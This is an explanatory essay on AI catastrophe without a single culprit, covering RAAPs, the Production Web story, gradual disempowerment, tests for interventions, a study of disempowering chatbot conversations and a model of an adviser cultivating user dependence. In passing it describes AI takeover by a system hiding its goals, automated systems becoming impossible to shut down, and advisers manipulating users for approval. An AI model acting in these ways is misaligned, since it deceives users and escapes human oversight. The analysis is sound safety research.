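# Choosing interventions against AI catastrophe when no single agent is the cause

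## What is an AI catastrophe with no adversary behind it?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) examines how the technology could end human life or people's ability to decide their own future. Most of it covers disasters with a culprit, either someone who uses an AI system as a weapon or an AI system with the wrong goals that escapes its operators and takes power. A smaller body of work describes disasters without a culprit. In these accounts, firms compete with each other, and so do governments. People and machines each do something that makes sense locally, but together their actions cause people to lose control of the economy and the state, or to die. *Agentless risk* is the risk of a catastrophe that many people, firms, states and AI systems produce by interacting, with none of them as its main cause.

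It is hard to know how to prevent an AI catastrophe with no adversary behind it, because most safety measures act on a particular AI system or person. For example, they make one AI system obedient or keep it away from one criminal. Researchers who worry about agentless risk have proposed better technical control of AI systems, agreements and regulation that restrain competition, AI systems designed to cooperate, and measures that keep people economically and politically powerful. The likelihood of such a catastrophe is disputed, but anyone choosing among these remedies first needs to understand what they are supposed to prevent.

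A small version of such a catastrophe happened in May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, uses this "flash crash" to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, a category in which no one is primarily responsible for the harm. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible as AI grows more powerful and widespread.

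### Structural risk

An earlier form of the idea is called *structural risk*. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that policy discussion divided the dangers into misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. Their counter-example is the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war.

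Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether the level of risk would change if one agent (a person, a company or a state) behaved differently. If the problem is one careless engineer, a careful engineer in the same job would fix it. In many situations, they argue, changing any single agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, and it is then more useful to ask what made a catastrophe so likely than what triggered it.

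They see AI and the circumstances in which people make decisions as affecting each other. AI can change those circumstances. If better data analysis lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that follows need not involve any AI system. Circumstances can also change how people build AI. Before a fatal crash in 2018, the software in an Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

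The Uber case is an accident with a structural cause, so the categories overlap. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author recommend treating structure as a lens for examining any risk. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is "structural", but one can still ask how much a given risk would shrink if the incentives changed.

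### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, had already described the idea in more mechanical terms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He used the term *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, for a process among many agents that tends to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps.

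Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and he tries to rejoin them. It is also agent-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on who does what. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route and the others tend to follow, but the group still reaches the same restaurant even if the person in front changes several times. To keep just one member away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person to break away. Critch thinks something similar may be true of some routes to human extinction. Aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough to prevent them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society around those systems and companies.

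A robust process probably has a *control loop* behind it, some feedback that corrects deviations. In the walk, the straggler notices the others getting ahead of him and hurries. In a market, competition has the same effect. A firm slower than its rivals loses business until it speeds up or closes, so the firms that remain are faster, even if no one wants them to be.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, explained in a forum comment that an "agnostic" analysis starts with roles, such as producer and consumer, because they explain the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them. The analyst looks first at the structure of the market (whether monopolies or unions exist, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators) and only then at what any given firm might do.

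RAAPs can be good. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation, which he regards as an attempt to set up a RAAP that would protect society. He prefers not to treat these processes as agents, because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. In discussing the older concept of structural risk, Whittlestone and her co-author call the reasoning behind their avalanche analogy essentially the same idea as Critch's. But Critch says the work on structural risk pays little attention to control loops, which are what he most wants people to look for.

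### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a fictional story, the Production Web, which he tells in several versions. Version 1a begins with researchers publishing an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that hold back fall behind, so all firms face strong pressure to follow.

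The closer a company comes to full automation, the faster it can negotiate and complete a deal. Over time, a small economy forms among the mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of precision manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. These firms form the production web, which can supply all its own needs without input from outside companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can, among other things, upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

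Up to this point people are benefiting, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. Each company's aim could loosely be described as maximizing production in its sector, but it is actually steered by a large, opaque set of numerical parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices in the early days of the software boom. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies. The paper trail ends there, so auditors learn little. The courts are no help either, because antitrust law is guided by consumer welfare and consumers are paying low prices. Even the companies' own board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it.

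Eventually people become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, people depend on them for basic needs, and nobody can stop them. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out, and people die.

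In version 1b, the first product is instead a coding assistant, so automation reaches engineers and chief technology officers first, and software that makes management decisions comes later. In version 1c, automation again starts with managers, but the surrounding institutions act differently. Some banks automate themselves and keep the web's business. Governments also resist more and demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries either loosen their rules too or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments can find no way to do it short of civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them.

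Each time, automation increases, human control decreases, and the ending is the same. Critch explains this with the control loop. Under competitive pressure to produce, it doesn't matter whether management or engineering is automated first, so long as somebody eventually automates both. It also doesn't matter whether automated rivals push out the banks or the banks automate themselves, because money ends up moving at machine speed either way. Someone who spotted the pressure early could have predicted, without knowing any of the particulars, that machines would replace people. Critch considers this the practical use of the concept.

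The pace can also vary. In another version, 1d, self-running software organisations broker deals in a new digital currency. They give away houses, feed much of the world for free, and begin covering the Earth's surface with factories early in their second year.

The pressure can also be military. In a companion story, two hostile countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's arsenal, and each threatens annihilation if it detects an attack. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers have orders to retaliate when the machine reports an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and everybody dies. Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make this accident less likely, but he also counts the practice of deterring threats with threats as an essential cause, so the same event can be both an accident and the result of a RAAP.

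### Two descriptions of the cause

One can explain everyone's death in the Production Web in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents caused it together, with each playing a significant part and none being the primary cause. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production caused it, through processes that first excluded people from control and eventually killed them. Critch considers the two explanations compatible and compares them to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body at different levels.

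The two views suggest different interventions. Someone who thinks in terms of agents will want every agent in the system, human or artificial, to have a suitably strong preference against the marginalisation and extinction of humanity. Someone who thinks in terms of the process will want to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch calls both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary". He concedes that the second kind needs more work, since nobody has yet established what level of competition is tolerable in any given industry, or what evidence would convince its firms that a new arrangement is more cooperative.

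### Gradual disempowerment

Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling of the story emphasizes the point when the automated companies can make everything they need and sell it to one another. From then on, neither production nor consumption gives the companies a reason to protect human well-being. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from companies to society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor an AI system that seeks power.

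Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two ways people keep large institutions roughly in line with what they want. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting, striking, or choosing which companies to buy from. Implicit control exists because institutions cannot function without people, and nobody exercises it deliberately. A café, for example, serves coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century, so Kulveit and colleagues describe the economy as still primarily people producing things for other people.

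The state similarly depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can stall or refuse to cooperate. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services with people. Culture's dependence on people limits how much harm it can do, because beliefs that ruin the community holding them tend to disappear with it. There have been many abhorrent regimes and ideologies, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, but all of them needed people to sustain them.

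Explicit control is the kind that constitutions and textbooks describe. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may well matter more, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work, pays the taxes and staffs the police, implicit control disappears. Explicit control then weakens too, because a strike has no force when the employer does not need the strikers, and elections can continue while the decisions that matter move elsewhere.

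Disempowerment can be more or less severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy even though the economy looks wealthy by the usual measures. Economic and political losses also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

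The two concepts overlap. A RAAP is a type of process that can have any outcome, including a war that ends within hours. Gradual disempowerment is one particular course of events, driven largely by competition. The Production Web fits both descriptions, but it includes companies whose software has objectives that nobody would have chosen, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system correctly did the task its operators set.

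### Takeover, and cases that mix the two

Most work on AI and extinction has focused instead on *takeover*, the seizure of control by one misaligned AI system or by several acting together. A misaligned system is one that pursues ends people do not want. In the familiar version, the system hides its goals until it is strong enough, then moves abruptly. Stopping this adversary in time would save everyone, whereas in the Production Web, stopping any one company early on would only have sent its customers to a competitor. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the same distinction between gradual scenarios and those in which AI systems rapidly seize control, though he faults the gradual ones for leaving out how people would fight back.

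Speed does not reliably separate the two, as the software organisations of version 1d show, and neither does violence. In Critch and Russell's retelling, humanity eventually has to decide when and how to shut the web down by physical means. At best, the shutdown succeeds but is followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, people end up in a military conflict with the automated companies, or die before they can organise a defence. Someone who saw only the war would see an adversary and miss the years of ordinary commerce that led to it.

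A real catastrophe could combine the two in more than one way. Slow erosion might leave a society too weak to withstand a sudden blow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of lesser disruptions until some critical event triggers the disaster. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as related work, describes both a slow catastrophe, in which society gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence and can end in sudden breakdowns. A hostile AI system would also have much less to overcome if a government had already handed its police and power grid to machines.

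An uncoordinated process can also produce a single dangerous agent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine a research group that deploys a powerful AI system to manage machine-learning development online. The system lacks one key ability, so people can still stop it. Around the same time, a second group releases an open-source algorithm. The first group's system learns of the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes unstoppable. People then face one machine, but neither group is solely responsible for it, and the two never coordinated on the combined effect of their decisions.

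### One user or many

Critch and Krueger also offer terms for describing what a piece of safety research covers. They view people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they count the parties on each side, humans first. "Single/single" delegation involves one human party and one AI system, "single/multi" one human party and several systems, "multi/single" several human parties and one system, and "multi/multi" several of each. A company or ministry can count as one party if it is organised well enough that an AI system could treat it as one person.

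Critch and Krueger use AI *alignment* to mean the problem of getting an AI system to behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The narrowest case is *single-user alignment*, in which an AI system reliably tries to do what its user or owner wants. Critch and Krueger found that most technical research on catastrophic risk up to 2020 had concentrated on single/single delegation, where one person or institution hands decisions to one AI system. They considered this understandable because getting a machine to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. *Multi-party delegation* is the multi/multi case, where many people or institutions hand decisions to many AI systems that affect one another.

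They expect the first case to turn into the second soon after anyone solves it. Once a single owner can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, which increases the number of human parties. The creators can also sell copies for profit, and other research groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own, which increases the number of systems.

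The Production Web is a case of multi-party delegation. Each company hands decisions to its own software, which deals with other companies' software. Single-user alignment concerns whether a company's software does what that company wants. It leaves open what happens among the companies, and researchers disagree about how much would still go wrong if every company's software did what its company wanted.

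## How do you judge an intervention when there is no one to defeat?

In an AI takeover, people either contain the dangerous system in time or fail to, and they can usually tell afterwards which happened. When no single agent causes the risk, there is no clear moment of success or failure, which changes what makes an intervention good.

Removing or correcting one actor achieves little when another is ready to take its place. In the Production Web, a firm that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about catastrophe scenarios in general. Blocking an essential step in one scenario lowers the risk of that scenario, but we can't draw conclusions about the overall risk without checking the other routes to the same outcome.

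People also have to maintain success once they achieve it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People can have that capacity in one decade and lose it in the next through a long series of local decisions to delegate, many of them sensible. Keeping it is more like keeping drinking water clean than winning a war. A city that has eliminated cholera must still treat its water every day, and it has a water department for that. Nobody has the equivalent job for humanity, because it has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed feedback mechanism to keep it on course.

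No single event would show that an intervention had succeeded, and perhaps none would show that it had failed. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent once people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. They add that this could happen while people remain materially prosperous. People could therefore become permanently disempowered without any disaster to show that a policy had failed.

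### Four tests

That leaves four questions to ask of any proposed intervention:

- Replacement: does the effect last if someone else takes over any actor's role?
- Loop: does it weaken the control loop behind the process?
- Competition: can people sustain it while firms and states go on competing?
- Lateness: can people still apply it when the process is well advanced?

A chief executive's personal promise to keep humans in charge fails the replacement test because the board can appoint someone else. A condition in every operating licence passes because it binds whoever holds the job.

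An intervention can outlast everyone involved without reducing the pressure on firms to remove people. A permanent public register of automated firms, for example, would record the process without slowing it. An intervention passes the loop test only if it changes the payoffs, so that a firm loses less by keeping people or gains less by removing them. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* accordingly treats avoiding unsafe processes as a problem of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested participants produce a chosen result.

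Restraint usually has trouble passing the competition test. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value an intervention gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They add that if some countries forgo the gains from AI and others don't, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence. Restraint may not face the same difficulty everywhere, though. Critch cites policy research indicating that competition has sometimes raised standards, or moved them towards the middle, and probably works differently from one industry to the next.

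Timing matters when judging an intervention because the evidence that it is needed may arrive late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that gradual disempowerment involves subtle losses of control, which people might not detect until they have already ceded authority. Whether they can then reverse it depends on what they have kept. Sienicki and Sienicki mention effective decision rights, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An intervention that needs all of these intact may still be a good one, but its supporters will have to argue for it before there is much evidence that it is necessary.

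A proposal that fails the replacement or loop test targets the wrong thing, at least for agentless risk. Failing the competition or lateness test is less serious, because an agreement among rivals might solve the first problem and starting early might solve the second. The tests would be misleading in a takeover, because if one AI system is the main cause of the danger, shutting it down is the right response.

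### Ten firms

In this invented example, ten firms each carry a tenth of a region's freight. An AI system runs each firm's pricing, routing and purchasing. At most of the firms, a human manager still approves every large contract, which takes a day. A firm that skips this approval can answer in a minute. Customers prefer quick answers, so a firm that keeps the approval step loses 3 per cent of its remaining business every quarter to firms that have dropped it. No manager wants to remove people from the industry, but they can all see that waiting for human approval loses business.

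| Action | Replacement | Loop | Competition | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut one firm | Fails | Fails | The firm stays shut, but rivals take its business | Passes while the other nine can serve its customers |
| Align one firm's AI | Fails | Fails, unless rivals have a reason to copy it | Passes only if alignment is cheap or attracts customers | Passes while the owner can still change the system |
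| Impose one rule on all ten | Passes if it binds new firms too | Passes for the conduct it covers | Needs enforcement, and no rivals outside the rule | Doubtful |
| Keep all ten dependent on people | Passes | Partly passes | Doubtful, since each firm gains by escaping | Fails |

Shutting one of the ten firms raises each remaining firm's share from 10 per cent to about 11. The remaining firms still lose business if they wait for a manager, and one of them will probably buy the closed firm's lorries. The closure would achieve more if that firm supplied the software that all ten use, but then it would nearly be the main cause, and the risk would no longer be agentless.

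Suppose engineers align one firm's AI with its owner. If the owner asks how to stop losing business, an honest system will identify the approval step as the cause. The owner may still decide to keep the managers, and an aligned system will carry out that decision, whereas a misaligned one might not. This is a real gain, but it doesn't reduce the business the firm loses by keeping them. At 3 per cent a quarter, the firm will have only about 54 per cent of its original business left after five years. The result would be better if customers preferred a firm whose system they could trust, because the other nine firms would then have a commercial reason to copy it.

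A rule that all ten firms must keep the approval step removes the penalty for keeping it, because everybody is equally slow. It also raises the reward for cheating, since a firm that secretly skips approvals would be the only fast one. Firms can split a large contract into twenty small ones, or employ a manager who signs whatever the system recommends. An eleventh firm across the border may ignore the rule. If the regulator acts late, the region's shops may already depend on deliveries that people are too slow to arrange, and the inspectors may be relying on the firms' own software to find out what happened.

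Keeping the firms dependent on people preserves *human leverage*, the power people have because firms and states need their work, money, taxes, votes or obedience. How much leverage people keep depends on what the firms need from them. If the firms need human drivers, a strike directly hurts the firm that provoked it. If they only need households to buy the goods they carry, the pressure is much weaker. A firm that dismisses its drivers saves all their wages but loses only a small part of their spending, because the drivers bought goods that all ten firms delivered. Dependence on customers may therefore limit how far the process can go but do little to discourage each step.

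Each firm also has a reason to stop depending on people. The first to buy driverless lorries gains on the rest, and firms that find enough business with other automated companies no longer need households as customers. After that, it is hard to make firms need people again. A government could order them to hire drivers, but the drivers would then depend on the government to keep enforcing the order. Policies on work and ownership try to preserve the power people have when firms need them, or to find a substitute for it, and they do better on this test if they start early.

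A common rule and the firms' dependence on people's work each require the other. The rule can stop the first firm from escaping that dependence and pulling the others after it. The people whose work the firms still need can insist that somebody enforces the rule.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They instead propose work on measuring the problem, preventing AI from accumulating too much influence, strengthening human influence, and what they call system-wide alignment. They think a robust response needs progress on all four.

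"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems have become. For politics, the proposed measures include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services. Because losses of human influence in one area can cause losses in another, the paper also recommends looking for early signs of feedback between them, for example by monitoring how AI takes part in lobbying.

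Measurement passes the replacement test, since a statistical series doesn't depend on who runs any particular firm. It is also fairly cheap, although firms may resist disclosure. It doesn't change the loop by itself, but its main value is early detection, which leaves more of the other options open.

The proposals for limiting AI influence act on the loop more directly. They include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some domains, and restrictions on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. A progressive tax on revenue generated by AI would reduce the advantage of replacing people, and some of the money could subsidise human participation in key sectors. Cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough would support these measures. General rules like these pass the replacement test, but Kulveit and colleagues concede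 that competition will weaken them over time and expect them to be mostly "stopgaps". A stopgap that lasted ten years could still be very valuable if people used the time well.

Proposals to strengthen human influence are more varied. Some concern institutions, such as making democratic procedures faster and more representative, or building institutions that keep serving people who have become economically unnecessary. Another is to require that AI systems or their outputs stay understandable, so that people can still navigate law or science on their own. Kulveit and colleagues also propose better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates that faithfully argue for a person's interests as fast as other AI systems work.

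Delegates do well on the competition test because they let people compete faster rather than requiring everyone to slow down. They do less well on the loop, because if each delegate pursues only its own client's advantage, the clients may end up in the same race with faster representatives. Restrictions on how fast institutions can act weaken the loop but are harder to sustain against competition. How late any of these measures could start would depend on how long the institutions that must adopt them remain accountable to people.

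Giving people more influence would not automatically produce better results. Kulveit and colleagues doubt, for instance, that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. A remedy can also shift the burden from one institution to another. If the state redistributes the wealth that AI produces, citizens regain some income but now rely on the state for it, while the state no longer relies on taxing their work. This would look like a success if we measured only household incomes, which is a reason to apply the loop test to the economy, culture and government together.

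System-wide alignment, or "ecosystem alignment", means preserving human values and agency across a whole society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. It targets the loop directly, and if it worked it would presumably also pass the replacement test. So far, though, it is a research field that Kulveit and colleagues propose, drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. They say we still lack a convincing picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. We can't apply the tests on competition or lateness until someone turns such a picture into a policy.

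### Measuring what has changed

Kulveit and colleagues list how to measure an intervention's effect among the unsolved research questions. In practice, researchers need to answer two others first. They need to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence, or they might count a useful tool as a loss. They also need to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, because otherwise they might judge an intervention successful for slowing a process that had already gone too far.

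Sienicki and Sienicki describe part of the problem as a gap between the consequential things AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the gap is only a way to organise the question, not something we can calculate. A widening gap would not prove that control had failed, because existing safeguards might still be enough, and a constant gap could already be unsafe.

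An evaluation also has to consider what would have happened without the policy. If Jedlička is right that gradual scenarios leave out how people would fight back, some resistance will come without any new policy. An evaluation that compares the outcome with a forecast of unresisted automation will wrongly credit the policy with the effects of that resistance. In the freight example, a government might credit its approval rule with the effects of a boycott that customers had already started against the fastest firms.

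### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these results. For example, a chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a delusion. It could also distort their judgments if they ask it to decide who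 is right in every family quarrel, or their actions if they have it write every message to their partner.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from none to severe on each kind of potential. Over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings. The filter kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that contained something moderate or severe.

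Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the chatbot had drafted. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, of actions in 0.018 per cent, and of value judgments in none. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

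About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all use.

To look for a trend, the team rated more than 500,000 further conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics. Newer Claude models were released around then, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

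Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. They also rated conversations above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on advice and regretted it. Approval is therefore a poor measure of whether a remedy works. Remedies may also be hard to sell, because a company that trained its chatbot to hand decisions back to users might please them less than a rival that did not. The usual training signal may not help much. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest did little to change how often such replies appeared.

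We can learn little about whole societies from this. The data cover one company's consumer service, and the method examines each conversation in isolation, so it can't follow a person over time. The definition is a more basic limit because it deliberately allows people to be situationally empowered whatever their circumstances. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner with very little freedom. A country where nobody's work or vote mattered could therefore score well if its citizens understood their position and acted on their own values within it.

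The low rate for software development shows how much the two kinds of disempowerment differ. A programmer who gets working code from a chatbot is hardly disempowered in the sense the ratings measure. But in the Production Web, automation starts with software and management, and a firm could replace its entire engineering department through a long series of conversations that were all rated "none".

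Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, then economically and culturally important work could move away from human values while people were still nominally doing it. The study did not test this, which would require comparing the output of such teams with that of people working alone.

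### A check that use can undo

Many safety checks take place before a product is released. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how such a check can be accurate when it is done but worthless later. In the model, an AI system can only give advice to a person, who is free to ignore it and at first mostly does.

The main variable is reliance, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the adviser sends a message, and reliance changes by this rule:

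reliance next round = (1 − δ) × reliance now + η × (1 − reliance now)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades when nothing maintains it, and η is how strongly the message builds dependence. η is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging message. The last bracket is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as it approaches 100 per cent. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who asks for directions, finds them usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

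The adviser earns approval in every round. A message that builds dependence is slightly less helpful, so it earns less approval at first. But people who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so the message brings in more approval later. If the relationship lasts long enough, the later gain exceeds the initial loss.

In Oberman's worked example, reliance does not fade. A dependence-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and, if sent to someone with no reliance yet, raises reliance by 0.01. The adviser then gains 0.01 extra units in each later round, but values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 rounds after the first message bring in about 0.097 units, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round raises the total to about 0.102, so cultivating dependence becomes worthwhile even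 though the adviser's objectives have not changed. If sessions never end, the formulas make it optimal to cultivate dependence for 64 rounds, after which about 47 per cent of the person's behaviour follows the advice.

A check at launch would certify the product, because reliance starts at zero. Checking each message separately wouldn't help. No message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance allows, so every message would pass even as reliance rises. Oberman proves that, for an adviser whose time horizon is unknown, no certificate based on the starting level of reliance can rule out a nearly total loss of what the person could otherwise guarantee for themselves.

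Two other safeguards do better. An external cap on reliance limits how much of that guarantee the person can lose, although the adviser may still try to increase reliance up to the cap. Frequent resets that erase accumulated reliance remove the adviser's incentive to build it, if they happen before the adviser can benefit. Resets don't limit influence within a session, which can be large if the person is trusting from the start. Neither safeguard reverses the effects of earlier advice on the person's situation, and both prevent some useful help.

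The result depends on the assumptions that the adviser optimises approval over many rounds and that reliance raises approval. It also assumes that the person either obeys the message or does what they would have done anyway, which leaves out the common case of using advice to form their own plan. Oberman limits his guarantees to a single relationship. Across a society, the officials who set the cap would also be using AI advisers, and he leaves open whether any cap would stay independent of the process it was supposed to limit.

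Evaluators should repeat their measurements while the system is in use, and should measure something that use can change. A regulator who found that the freight firms' managers overruled the software in a tenth of cases in the first year would have learned little about how often they would do so in the fifth year. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly suggests tracking human control over time, which might reveal a decline before the worst effects arrive.

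### Readings for a whole economy

The labour share is the best-established indicator of people's economic position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines it as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. The US labour share fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a first estimate of 53.8 per cent for the same quarter of 2025, which was also a record low.

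The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts a falling labour share, but so do other theories. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decades-long decline to weaker unions and to globalisation, which moved well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad, and mentions automation and possibly AI only as more recent influences. Short-term changes in prices and profits also affect the share, which can fall when pay lags behind prices, even if machines replace no workers. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6 per cent but fell by 3.3 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, while profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43 per cent.

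Productivity is just as hard to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent while hours worked grew by only 0.1 per cent. Firms replacing people with AI would produce figures like these. But productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, about the same as its average since 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) interpreted figures from earlier in the year as a recovery from the post-pandemic slump.

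The job market shows little sign that employers have stopped needing people. In September 2026 there were 7.5 million job openings and 1.6 million layoffs, and 3.4 million workers quit, which people seldom do unless they expect to find another job. There could still be trouble in particular occupations or age groups that these totals don't show, and they cover only work, which is just one source of human leverage. They also don't measure who makes a firm's decisions, so they wouldn't reveal if a company kept its entire staff while its software chose what they did.

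Revisions also make it harder to judge a policy by the labour share. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 per cent, and Quartz (2026) later reported a revised figure of 53.7. That 0.4-percentage-point change is half the fall between the first estimates for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The second-quarter figure was 52.8 per cent in September, so the bureau must have revised it upwards if 53.0 was a record low in November. A tax or hiring rule could be working as intended, raising the labour share by a few tenths of a point, and nobody would be able to tell for several months.

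## Would aligning every AI system to its user be enough?

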